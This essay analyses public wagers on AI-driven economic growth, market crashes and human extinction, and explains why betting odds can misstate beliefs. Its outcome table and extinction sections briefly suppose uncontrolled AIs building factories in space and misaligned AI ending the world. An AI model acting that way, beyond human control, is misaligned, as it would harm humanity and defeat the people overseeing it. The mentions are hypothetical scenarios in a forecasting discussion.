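In the bet described by Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, either of these is plausible:

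- real world output is at least four times its 2024 level
- real world output is at most half its 2024 level.

Karnofsky wins $5,000 from Caplan if world output quadruples in 20 years, and otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. At these stakes, Karnofsky breaks even if the probability of quadrupling is 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. Quadrupling in 20 years would require average growth of 7.2% a year, while growth of 3% a year would multiply output by only 1.8. Karnofsky believes he would have lost this bet in every earlier 20-year period in history.

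The bet pools the two outcomes, so only their combined probability matters. Someone who gives 16% to the boom and 2% to the collapse would take Karnofsky's side, and so would someone who gives the reverse, though the first is mostly hopeful about AI and the second mostly afraid of it. Karnofsky's willingness to bet is therefore almost no evidence of how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. If he wins, the result will count against Caplan's view that AI will change things slowly, but only the details will show whether optimists or pessimists were closer to the truth.

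Karnofsky was thinking partly of a boom in which AI systems produce huge amounts for their own purposes, perhaps in outer space, without enriching humans or attacking them. Official statistics might omit this output, but Caplan has agreed to count it. MacAskill's bet relies on the official US series, so such output might not help him win.

The collapse doesn't have to involve AI. Karnofsky wanted the bet to capture AI making things "extremely crazy", but the winning conditions don't mention a cause, so he would also win if a nuclear war halved world output. One reader on Bet On It put Karnofsky's chances at about 10% and thought much of that came from the risk of war.

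Caplan is also the judge. This is less unfair to Karnofsky than it sounds, because Caplan only has to find it plausible that output crossed the threshold. Readers asked what would happen if AI made most goods extremely cheap. Adjusting for inflation solves the problem if all prices fall together, but Caplan would face a harder choice about how to measure total output if manufactured goods became almost free while services provided by people stayed expensive.

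### Seventeen conditions for a normal economy

In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a bet with a much earlier deadline, staking $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. He explains, in a passage Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, that he chose economic measures because they are more or less objective, whereas people can keep redefining AGI.

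Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces the conditions. All 17 must hold for deBoer to win:

| Area | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment is at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force; no occupational category has lost half its jobs |
| Output | GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; productivity has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years |
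| Prices and companies | The S&P 500 share index is no more than 60% down or 225% up; inflation has averaged between −2% and 18%; the median Fortune 500 profit margin is 2% to 35%; the five largest companies make up at most 65% of the index |
| Office work | Employment in professional and business services is down by at most 35%, and in five occupations, including law and software, by at most 45%; real pay in computing and mathematics is down by at most 60%; graduates still earn at least 30% more than people who finished only high school |
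| Inequality | The Gini coefficient is below 0.60; the top 1% receive less than 35% of income; the top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth; median household income has fallen by at most 40% relative to the mean |

Most of these limits look very safe, and several readers mocked deBoer for making them so wide. But he needs all of them. If *n* independent conditions each hold with probability *p*, they all hold with probability *pⁿ*. For 17 conditions, this gives:

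| Chance that each condition holds | Chance that all 17 hold |
|---|---|
| 99% | 84% |
| 97% | 60% |
| 95% | 42% |
| 90% | 17% |

DeBoer could be 97% sure of every condition and still have about a 40% chance of losing. If he were about 96% sure of each, his chance of winning would be even.

The conditions aren't independent, however, because one severe crisis would probably break several of them at once. If they always held or failed together, 97% on each would mean 97% overall. Manifold's traders appear to expect a strong connection. In Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, the prices of the individual conditions run from 71% to 92%, and multiplying all 17 gives about 8%, but the market on the full set stood at 61%. That is close to 71%, the highest figure consistent with the individual prices, since the full set can't be more likely to hold than its least likely condition.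 Some of the individual prices may also be too low, because traders who push a price from 92% to 99% have to tie up their play money until 2029 for a very small profit.

The weakest condition, at 71%, is the one about occupational categories. It is unclear whether these are the two dozen or so major groups in US labour statistics or the hundreds of detailed occupations. If the condition covers 800 detailed occupations, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of losing half its jobs, there is a 55% chance that at least one will do so. DeBoer could then lose because AI had replaced most translators, even if the rest of the economy had barely changed. The economist Arnold Kling thought this condition might have been rash. Leaving it aside, he gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning.

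In a comment on Kling's post, deBoer said he had struggled to find thresholds that disasters unrelated to AI would not cross. Unemployment had reached about 15% in the pandemic, so he set the threshold at 18%. With a lower threshold, smaller effects of AI would count, but an ordinary recession would also be more likely to cross it. Two commenters on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* agreed to bet on whether US unemployment would average more than 8% in 2027, with proposed stakes of $2,000 against $1,000. Unemployment averaged slightly more than 8% in 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI.

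Alexander declined the three-year deadline. He replied that his median for AGI was "more like early 2030s" and that such large economic effects might take a few more years, according to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026). He offered to make the same bet for 2036. DeBoer saw this as a retreat from a bold claim to a safer one, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026).

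That criticism would be fairer to people who had predicted an upheaval within three years. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the same week that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. By contrast, *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 25% chance that it will actually be doing half of them less than three years after it becomes able to. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6%. AI could break some of deBoer's conditions well before it did half of all knowledge work, but someone with these views had no obvious reason to accept even odds for early 2029.

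But the two men could not change the date to 2036 and keep the same thresholds, because a fairly good decade would exceed them. Over ten years, GDP growth of 3.1% a year would exceed deBoer's limit of 35%, and productivity growth of 1.9% a year would exceed the 20% limit. The same totals would indicate an upheaval if reached in three years. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested keeping an early deadline and looking for a smaller change, such as a 10% fall in knowledge-work employment by about 2030.

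### A crash measured by revenue

In 2025, Remmelt Ellen, who wanted people to organise against AI companies, bet the trader Marcus Abramovitch that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Ellen staked $5,000 against $25,000. He would win if at least two of these happened:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million
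- Nvidia's data centre revenue was below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

These conditions did not fit Ellen's prediction very well. He expected a crash by 2029, not necessarily by 2026, and thought investment would probably collapse while customers mostly kept paying for their subscriptions. He had suggested measures such as the number of venture capital deals and Anthropic's valuation. Abramovitch wanted to exclude falls caused by interest rates or tariffs, and either man could point to ways a single funding round might distort the figures. They compromised on revenue, which was easier to verify but, as Ellen admitted, only an indirect measure of what he believed.

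Ellen first gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, which would have made the bet worth $2,500 to him on average. He later lowered his estimate to 12.5% because revenues were growing quickly, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250. Abramovitch had put Ellen's chance at about 4%.

OpenAI's revenue then reached about $13 billion in 2025, roughly eight times its threshold in the bet. Participants in the AI Digest survey had also underestimated AI revenue growth. By early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each already passed their revenue thresholds for the full year. Ellen could no longer win, whatever happened to Nvidia, and Abramovitch asked him to pay.

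The bet was therefore decided months before its deadline, but it did not show that a crash was unlikely. If OpenAI's revenue had fallen by half in 2026, many investors would have called it a disaster, yet Ellen would still have been far from winning. Moll and MacAskill avoided this problem by measuring growth from the latest peak. Under a similar rule, such as a 50% fall from the highest earlier revenue, the threshold would have risen as the companies grew, but the bet still would not have covered a collapse in investment.

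### How much these bets say about catastrophe

A bet on growth is also a bet on catastrophe only if the two tend to come together, and people who worry about AI disagree about whether they do. In his 2021 argument with Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the world economy was more likely to double within four years, before the world ended, under Christiano's view of the future than under his own. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, and gave more than a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity before it transforms the economy could agree with Moll about GDP.

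Most people who take AI risk seriously probably see some connection between explosive growth and catastrophe, because an AI that can run most of the economy could also do a lot of damage. To use invented numbers, suppose someone gives explosive growth a 20% chance by the end of 2033. They put the later risk of catastrophe at 15% if the growth happens and 5% if it doesn't, which makes 7% overall (0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5%). Their estimate should rise to 15% if MacAskill wins, but fall only to 5% if Moll wins. Someone who thinks the risk is the same either way should not change their estimate.

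The bets also treat the same events differently. Supposing each event happened before the relevant deadline, the likely winners would be:

| Event | US growth bet | Caplan and Karnofsky | DeBoer's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sets off lasting growth of 20% a year | MacAskill's side | Karnofsky | Alexander |
| Growth rises to 5% a year and jobs hold up | Moll's side | Caplan | DeBoer |
| An AI-designed pandemic kills a tenth of humanity | Moll's side | Probably Caplan | Unclear |
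| A war unrelated to AI halves world output | Moll's side | Karnofsky | Probably Alexander |
| Uncontrolled AIs build vast factories in space | Depends on the official figures | Karnofsky | DeBoer, if life on Earth stays normal |

The pandemic would be one of the worst events in history, but Caplan could still win. If world output had grown by 3% a year until 2034, it would then have to fall by 63% to reach half its 2024 level. A disaster that large might leave nobody able to collect the money. A few thousand dollars could also mean very little in a world rich enough for Karnofsky to win.

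For a market crash, even the direction of the connection to AI risk is uncertain. Abramovitch and Ellen both expected AI to develop more gradually than in *AI 2027*, so neither was betting on an imminent superintelligence. Ellen saw the wager as a hedge. He thought a crash would be an opportunity to make AI safer, and planned to use his winnings to organise resistance to the AI companies while they were weak.

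## Why betting odds can misstate what people believe

Remmelt Ellen's plan for his winnings affects what we can infer about his beliefs from his bet on an AI market crash. The odds were 5 to 1, so he could expect to lose money once he had lowered his estimate of the chance of a crash to 12.5%. But he wanted to use the winnings against AI companies while they were weak, so he may have valued a dollar more in a crash than otherwise. If he valued it 1.4 times as much, the bet was still fair to him at 12.5%.

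The break-even calculation assumes that people care only about expected money and value a dollar equally whatever happens. When that is untrue, the probability calculated from the stakes can differ from the one they believe.

### Ramsey, de Finetti and the betting quotient

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently developed the subjective theory of probability. It treats a probability as one person's degree of belief, so two reasonable people with the same evidence can have different probabilities. *The subjective theory*, by the philosopher Donald Gillies, explains how they proposed to measure it. Ramsey rejected asking people how strongly they feel, because people often have no feeling about the things they believe most firmly. He defined the strength of a belief as how far someone is prepared to act on it, and a bet is an action whose odds can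 express that strength as a number.

In Gillies's version, a psychologist called Ms A measures the belief of Mr B. He names a number *q*, which is his betting quotient. Only then does Ms A choose the stake *S*, which can be positive or negative. Mr B pays *qS* and receives *S* if the event happens. If he believes that the event has probability *p*, he expects to gain:

(*p* − *q*)*S*

If Mr B names a number above *p*, Ms A can choose a positive stake, and he will expect to lose. If he names one below *p*, she can choose a negative stake, and he will again expect to lose. He avoids an expected loss only if *q* equals *p*. Alex Tabarrok's proposal that Nate Silver should let a coin toss choose his side works the same way. Most public bettors don't have this reason to be honest, because they already know which side they want when they negotiate the odds.

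De Finetti had his students name quotients for Italian football matches. He also invited the porter, who knew more about football and nearly always did best.

Gillies thinks bets measure many beliefs reasonably well, but not belief in a universal scientific law. Nobody could win a bet that a law holds everywhere and always, however likely it seemed. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, raise a different objection: a bet can affect the event. Someone might give themselves a 40% chance of finishing a book this year, but a 70% chance if they had $1,000 riding on it. The odds they accept would then reflect the 70%. This hardly matters for a bet on US economic growth, but could matter if an AI company's staff bet on their own release dates.

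In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who has beliefs of various strengths but no preferences. The monk has no reason to accept or refuse any bet, so a belief can't simply be a willingness to bet. A defender of betting could reply that it is still a useful way to measure the beliefs of people who do have preferences, but their bets then depend on those preferences as well as their beliefs.

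### What a dollar is worth if the event happens

Suppose someone can stake $1 to win $4 if an event happens, and they give it probability *p*. Let *m* be the value to them of an extra dollar if the event happens, divided by its value if it doesn't. Winning is then worth 4*m* and losing costs 1, so they should accept when:

4*mp* ≥ 1 − *p*

Solving for *p* gives the lowest probability at which the bet is worthwhile:

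*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + 4*m*)

| Value of a dollar if the event happens (*m*) | Lowest probability at which to accept |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 6% |

For someone who risks *a* to win *b*, the threshold is *a*/(*a* + *mb*), which is the ordinary break-even probability when *m* is 1.

An opponent with the same *m* has the same threshold, but should accept when *p* is below it. If *m* is 0.25 for both bettors, their bet shows that one bettor's *p* is above 50% and the other's is below it, although the odds suggest a threshold of 20%.

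Two people can bet against each other without disagreeing about the probability if *m* differs between them. Suppose both give the event a 25% chance. The one betting that it will happen has an *m* of 2, so their threshold is 11%. The one betting against it has an *m* of 0.5, so their threshold is 33%. Both expect to gain because 25% is above the first threshold and below the second.

### The growth bet

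The bet on explosive growth has these odds, with William MacAskill risking $10,000 to win $40,000 from Benjamin Moll. Its written terms give an "implied probability" of 20%, which is correct only if *m* is 1.

MacAskill's allies Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen would receive cash. Explosive growth would probably make them richer, and an extra dollar is usually worth less to a richer person. Economists often assume that its value is inversely proportional to income, so someone whose income doubles has an *m* of 0.5 and a threshold of 33%. The bet requires growth of only 15%, and if their incomes grew by the same amount, *m* would be 0.87 and the threshold 22%. The distortion is therefore large only if they expect their incomes to grow by much more than 15%. Someone who expected to lose their job to AI might have an *m* above 1.

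According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, if MacAskill won, Moll would give the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks. If MacAskill thinks the charity could do twice as much good per dollar during an economic explosion, his threshold is 11%. But the money might do less good then, because it could arrive too late to make AI safer or the charities might already have plenty of donors. If he thinks it would do only a quarter as much good, his threshold is 50%. He would pay Moll in cash if he lost, so *m* also depends on how he values a dollar for the charity compared with a dollar of his own.

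Moll's side is also hard to interpret, because he might approve of the charity. If giving it a dollar felt like losing only 50 cents, he should accept the bet as long as he put the chance of explosive growth below 33%.

The bettors adjust all the amounts for inflation, so the $40,000 will buy the same goods in 2033 as it does now. But the problem remains, because MacAskill or anyone else may not value those goods as much then.

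### Risk aversion and hedging

Most people dislike large risks, so they refuse some bets that would make them money on average. Suppose a bettor values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to their wealth, and the event affects them only through the bet. If they have $1 million, they should take MacAskill's side when they give explosive growth at least a 20.4% chance, which is close to the 20% at which the bet breaks even on average. With $100,000 they need 23.8%, and with $20,000 they need 38.7%.

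Risk aversion affects Moll's side too. Someone with $100,000 who is asked to risk $40,000 should accept only if they put the chance of explosive growth below 15.7%. Two people with $100,000 each therefore won't make this bet if both their estimates lie between 15.7% and 23.8%, even if those estimates differ.

Risk aversion prevents some bets, but on its own it doesn't stop the break-even probability from being a lower bound on a bettor's confidence. A risk-averse person accepts a bet only if they think they are at least that likely to win. David Levy, who bet more than half his annual income on beating chess programs, probably thought his chance of winning was well above 50%.

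Hedging is more misleading, because it gives people a reason to bet on things they think unlikely. Someone who owns a lot of AI shares might bet on a crash as insurance. They would be poorer after a crash, so the winnings would be worth more to them and their *m* would be above 1.

The economics blogger Noah Smith gives a purer example in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). He bet the economist Brad DeLong, at odds of 50 to 1, that US inflation would exceed 5% by July 2015, which seems to show that he thought the chance was at least 1/51, or about 2%. But he had also bet against high inflation with Patrick Chovanec, giving odds of 25 to 1, which seems to show that he thought the chance was at most 1/26, or about 4%.

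Smith could have made both bets whatever he thought the chance of high inflation was, because together they could not lose him anything. High inflation would win him 50 pizza dinners and cost him 25, while low inflation would win him one and cost him one. An observer who knew about both bets might still conclude from the odds that his estimate was between 2% and 4%.

Smith could not lose if the two bets had the same conditions. In *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!*, DeLong (2014) quotes the terms of his own bet, which required unemployment to average at least 6% over the same year. If the bet with Chovanec lacked this condition, Smith would have owed 26 dinners after a burst of inflation with low unemployment.

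### Delay and default

The growth bet ends as soon as official data show a qualifying quarter, but Moll's side has to wait until early 2034 to win. MacAskill's side would therefore collect early if it won but pay late if it lost. If the growth came in 2030 and a bettor could earn 5% a year above inflation, winnings paid then would be worth about 1.22 times (1.05⁴) the same amount paid in 2034. That lowers the threshold for MacAskill's side from 20% to 17%.

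Prepayment has the opposite effect on the person who pays. Matthew Barnett gave Bryan Caplan $500 at the start of their six-year bet on economics exams. Invested at 5% a year, that money would have grown to $670. If he receives $1,000 for winning, he needs a 67% chance of winning to break even, although the bet is nominally at even odds.

A bettor may also doubt that the loser will pay. The growth bettors rely on an honour commitment backed by their reputations. Someone on MacAskill's side who saw a 25% chance of default should count only three quarters of the winnings:

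1 / (1 + 4 × 0.75) = 25%

The risk of not being paid is probably greater for MacAskill's side. Andrew Ho would owe $200,000 if he lost but collect only $50,000 if he won, and the larger debt is harder to pay. If nobody could collect after the event, *m* would be zero and no probability below 100% would justify the bet.

Several distortions combine by multiplication. A bettor who would value money half as much after explosive growth, would receive it four years early, and saw a 25% chance of default would have an *m* of 0.5 × 1.22 × 0.75, or about 0.46, and a threshold of 35%.

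### An opponent who accepts too quickly

A bettor can also learn from an opponent's willingness to bet. Suppose a bettor gives an event a 30% chance and offers to stake $1 to win $4, and a stranger accepts. If people like this stranger are twice as likely to accept when the event isn't going to happen as when it is, the bettor should change their odds on the event from 3:7 to 3:14. That is about an 18% chance, below the 20% needed to break even, so the bettor should want to withdraw.

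People who fear that the other bettor knows more than they do may refuse to bet even on a belief they sincerely hold. That fear is sensible when the other bettor is a stranger who might work at an AI company and know what it is about to release. Moll and MacAskill had less reason to worry, because both relied mainly on public arguments about the economy.

People also refuse bets for more ordinary reasons. Dourado suggests in *Some points on betting* that Tyler Cowen is famous enough to receive an exhausting number of challenges. An economist writing on Econlib compares people who demand bets to eight-year-olds who dare a boy to pull a girl's ponytail and call him afraid if he refuses.

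### When small stakes help

Shrinking the stakes reduces the distortion from risk aversion. If Caplan has $100,000, he can bet $100 without caring much about risk. In the earlier example, the threshold fell from 38.7% to 20.4% when the bettor's wealth rose from $20,000 to $1 million. Making the bet 50 times smaller instead would have had the same effect.

But it doesn't work for someone who already has an interest in the outcome. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed this in a 1988 paper that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. They studied three ways of getting a probability from an expert:

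- **Lotteries:** the expert compares a prize that depends on the event with the same prize at a known chance.
- **Scoring rules:** the expert earns more for a more accurate forecast.
- **Promissory notes:** the expert prices a note that pays out if the event happens.

If the expert values every dollar equally, all three methods give their true probability. If not, the lottery still works as long as the expert has no other stake in the event. The size of the prize doesn't affect the result because the same prize is on both sides of the comparison. The other two methods work only if the payments are also very small. If the expert has another stake in the event, all three can give the wrong answer.

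The threshold formula shows why small bets don't solve the second problem. If explosive growth would halve the value of a dollar to someone, it would also halve the value of a cent. Nau (1995), in *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*, concludes that small money gambles reveal probabilities distorted by the value of money in each outcome. In symbols, a person with belief *p* has the betting quotient:

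*q* = *mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 50% and *m* at 0.25, *q* is 20%. The same person's quotient for the event *not* happening is 80%, so the two add up to 100%, as probabilities should. Ramsey and de Finetti proved that quotients obey the rules of probability if and only if nobody can combine bets at those quotients into a certain loss. But distorted quotients can also obey these rules, so checking whether someone's bets are consistent won't reveal the distortion.

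Very small stakes create a new problem because, as Ramsey worried, people may not take them seriously. Gillies replies that an experimenter can usually find an amount large enough for someone to take seriously but too small to harm them. That may be true of private bets, but public bettors also have reputations to protect.

Suppose winning a public bet brings pride worth $100, and losing brings embarrassment as bad as losing $100. Someone who stakes $1 to win $4 is then risking the equivalent of $101 to win $104, mostly in reputation, so they need a 49% chance of winning to break even, not 20%. With MacAskill's stakes of $10,000 against $40,000, the same $100 would raise the break-even chance only from 20% to 20.1%.

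Losing a bet at long odds may do little harm to a bettor's reputation, since everyone expected the loss, while making the bet may bring a lot of attention. Noahpinion's *In which Balaji gives away at least a million dollars* describes an extreme case, in which the investor Balaji Srinivasan made a $1 million bet that, by Noah Smith's calculation, would lose him money whatever happened. Srinivasan said he wanted to draw attention to the coming collapse of the dollar. His odds weren't informative despite the large stakes, because he was using the money to buy publicity.

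The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage on ten AI tasks puts less money at risk than its fairly large stakes suggest. They have pledged that Brundage will donate $20,000 and Marcus $2,000 whoever wins, and the result decides only who chooses the charity.

Suppose that Brundage thinks money does 90% as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $2,000 and winning gains him $200. The ratio is still 10 to 1, but a reputation worth $10,000 either way would overwhelm both amounts:

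12,000 / (12,000 + 10,200) ≈ 54%

These figures are invented, but they show how the published odds could imply 91% when Brundage needed to be only slightly more than 54% confident to take the bet. Marcus and Brundage's added note is better evidence of what he believed, because they wrote that the odds reflect his strong confidence.

### Do bets reveal beliefs?

The economists who argue about this mostly agree that hedging and reputation play a role, but disagree about how much. Tabarrok holds that willingness to bet signals honest belief. Caplan takes a harsher view in Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), writing that he used to think people who bet were fools, but now thinks people who don't bet are "knaves". One reader replied that betting depends on a person's attitude to risk as well as their confidence.

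Smith likes the idea of making people bet on their claims, but thinks Caplan and Tabarrok make a common mistake about finance. A bet is an investment, and the risk of an investment depends mainly on how it relates to everything else the investor owns. An observer would need to see someone's whole portfolio to learn what they believe about inflation. Smith also points out that people bet for fun, ego or an excuse to eat pizza. In a tweet that Smith quotes, Cowen put it more strongly, saying that portfolios reveal beliefs, while bets reveal "personality traits and public posturing".

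In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, published on Bet On It, Caplan replies that nobody can infer a stranger's beliefs from their portfolio. Most people rarely change their investments, and even Nobel-winning economists admit to using simple rules of thumb. People also consider decisions separately, so when they bet on inflation, they think about inflation and not about how the bet fits with their mortgage.

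Tabarrok agrees that portfolios don't reveal beliefs, but for a different reason. They would do so only if trading were free and there were an asset for every possible future. Because many of those assets don't exist, most bets are also hard to hedge. For example, he once bet Caplan about how an expert would answer a particular question, and no financial market offered a way to hedge that bet.

People can also believe a forecast without having a reason to invest based on it. If someone predicts low unemployment, Cowen may ask why they don't put all their money into shares. In Econlib's *bets beat the market epistemically*, Caplan replies that share prices might already reflect low unemployment. In that case, the person has no reason to buy shares but still has a good reason to bet against someone who disagrees.

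Cowen replied on Marginal Revolution that small bets are like supporting a sports team, because the reward is mostly pride. He argued that people who barely adjust their portfolios must be nearly indifferent among a wide range of them, and a small bet keeps them within that range. He also noted that Caplan was known for arguing that people become more rational as their private stakes rise, which makes it odd to trust what they do when the stakes are tiny. He thinks the best evidence of what people believe is whom they marry and how they spend their money and time.

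Caplan has the better argument about ordinary people. Someone who never thinks about what a dollar will be worth after explosive growth will bet as if *m* were 1, and the usual calculation will be right. But Caplan concedes that the standard theory probably works fairly well for sophisticated investors, and many of the people who bet on AI are traders, economists and philosophers. Ellen described his bet as a hedge. Caplan's defence is therefore weakest for the bettors whose beliefs about AI most interest other people.

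Betting could still make people more careful and precise, as Tabarrok claims, even if the odds were a poor measure of belief. For example, negotiating Moll's rule about recessions made the growth bet clearer, regardless of how much MacAskill values the winnings.

Cowen returned to the subject in 2016, after losing a bet with Caplan about US unemployment. He complained that betting locks people into positions, gives them an outcome to root for and turns the result into a contest over status. Caplan answered on Econlib that being locked into a clear position is good, and that rooting is harmless if neither bettor can affect the result. A reader added that someone who changes their mind can pay to end the bet or make the opposite bet with someone else.

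Caplan partly agreed with Cowen about status but welcomed the effect, because he thought a loser should lose some credibility. Another reader objected that someone who takes 20-to-1 odds on an event with a 10% chance has made a good bet but will probably lose it. If audiences punish that loss as severely as a failed prediction at even odds, people who worry about unlikely disasters will have another reason not to bet.

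## How people bet on human extinction

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win. In The Common Reader's *Betting on Armageddon Then and Now*, a man called Larry offers to bet the essayist $10,000 that AI will wipe out humanity within five years. The essayist thinks an AI catastrophe is possible but sees that anyone who takes the other side can't lose, because Larry would owe $10,000 if humanity survived and nobody would be left to pay him if it didn't. Longer odds wouldn't help Larry, because money would be worthless after extinction.

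A prediction market has the same problem. A share that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless to anyone who plans to hold it until then, even if they think extinction is 90% likely. A trader might still buy one to resell to someone more worried about extinction. *Bets on an Extreme Future* similarly recommends betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and know more. But the price would then depend on what traders expect other traders to think.

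Traders could sensibly price a share that pays $1 if humanity *survives*, but the price would not show how likely they think extinction is. Someone who plans to save their money anyway can ignore the risk of extinction when pricing the share, because extinction would make their savings equally worthless. If safe investments earn 3% a year above inflation, this person should pay about 89 cents for a share that pays an inflation-adjusted dollar in four years. An observer might mistake the 11-cent discount for an 11% chance of extinction, when it reflects only interest.

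### Paying first

A prepaid extinction bet avoids the problem by reversing the order of payment:

1. The optimist pays the pessimist when the bet begins.
2. The pessimist can spend the money while the world still exists.
3. If humanity survives to a set date, the pessimist repays the money with a premium.
4. If it doesn't, the debt disappears.

Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He announced it in January 2017, just after sending Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with goals contrary to human ones has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

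Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* reproduces the detailed terms, which Yudkowsky wrote. Under these terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, so Caplan would win even if AI killed nearly everyone. He would also win if a person deliberately ended the world using an AI under their control, but this clause can hardly affect the money, since he couldn't collect after the world ended. He said he would therefore have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

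A much larger bet followed in 2024, when Vasco Grilo approached Greg Colbourn. Grilo had mostly donated to AI safety but had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause, and he wanted more money to give to it. Colbourn expected AGI within five years and put the chance of doom at about 90% if it arrived. Grilo put the risk of human extinction from all causes at one in ten million per year.

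In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) says he sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, then in January 2028 they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses.

Colbourn has since made a smaller bet with Caplan, on the same terms as Yudkowsky's. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying him $250. Colbourn owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan liked this bet much more than the first because he would double his money in under four years. He wrote that pessimists should like it more too, since AI had advanced faster than most people expected in 2017.

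| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if humanity survives | Due | Annual cost to the pessimist, above inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | January 2030 | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | January 2028 | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | January 2030 | 21% |

### When a pessimist should accept

In all three bets, the pessimist promised to repay twice what the optimist paid. Let *p* be the probability of extinction before the repayment date, *t* the number of years until then, and *r* the real interest rate (the rate above inflation) at which the pessimist could otherwise borrow. At that rate, $2 due in *t* years is equivalent to 2/(1 + *r*)^*t* dollars today. The pessimist has to pay only if humanity survives, so for each dollar received, the bet is worthwhile if:

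1 > (1 − *p*) × 2 / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Solving for *p* gives the pessimist's threshold:

*p* > 1 − 0.5(1 + *r*)^*t*

Colbourn's bet with Caplan runs for about 3.6 years. At a real interest rate of 5%, 1.05^3.6 is about 1.19, and half of that is 0.60, so the threshold is 40%. The 2017 bet runs for about 13 years:

| Real interest rate | Threshold, 2017 bet | Threshold, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
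| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | None | 30% |
| 20% | None | 4% |

"None" means the bet is worthwhile even if extinction is impossible, because the bet costs less than the loan. The thresholds for Grilo's bet are within two percentage points of those for the 2026 bet.

The 2017 bet is therefore very weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 5% above inflation, he should have taken the bet whether he put the chance of extinction at 10% or 95%. Caplan described the bet as primarily about whether real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

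The formula also assumes that the pessimist spends the money before extinction. If he saves it, he can only lose, because the money matters only if humanity survives, and then he holds $250 and owes $500. A commenter on Grilo's post made this point, saying that what matters is how much a person consumes, not how much money they have.

The optimist's side can be even less informative. Grilo would otherwise have invested his €10,000 in global shares, which he expected to return 5% a year above inflation and so grow to 1.20 times their value over 3.67 years. The bet would double his money if Colbourn paid in full, so to match the shares, Grilo needed to receive 1.20/2, or 60%, of the promised amount on average. Extinction would have made the shares worthless too, so this 60% mainly measures how far he had to trust Colbourn. Someone who thought extinction had a 50% chance, but planned to save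 the money anyway, could have taken Grilo's side and expected to do well.

At zero interest, Colbourn would break even if the chance of extinction by the deadline was 50%. Grilo notes that Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, so Colbourn expected to lose a little. But Colbourn expected his investments in start-ups and cryptocurrency to more than double by then if humanity survived. With returns that high, he should have wanted the money even if he thought extinction was impossible.

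### Would sincere pessimists borrow?

Caplan ended his 2026 announcement by saying that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years. He thought pessimists would "obviously" do so if they took their own view seriously.

A bank loan works like a prepaid extinction bet, since the bank can't collect after extinction either. Someone who can borrow at 10% above inflation should choose the loan over a bet that costs 21%, whatever they think the chance of extinction is. A bet that passes the threshold in the table is better than doing nothing, but it can still be worse than a loan. One of Grilo's readers argued that Colbourn had made a bad bet because he could have borrowed the €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 four years later.

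Caplan's logic is sound if credit is cheap. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction in four years' time, and otherwise expects to work for another 30 years on the same pay. Suppose also that they can borrow at zero real interest, and that the value they get from an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what they already spend. They should then spend 79% more than they earn for four years and, if they survive, 11% less than they earn for the next 30. They would need to borrow about three years' pay. But if they thought the chance of extinction was 10%, they should spend only about 10% more than they earn, too little for anyone else to notice.

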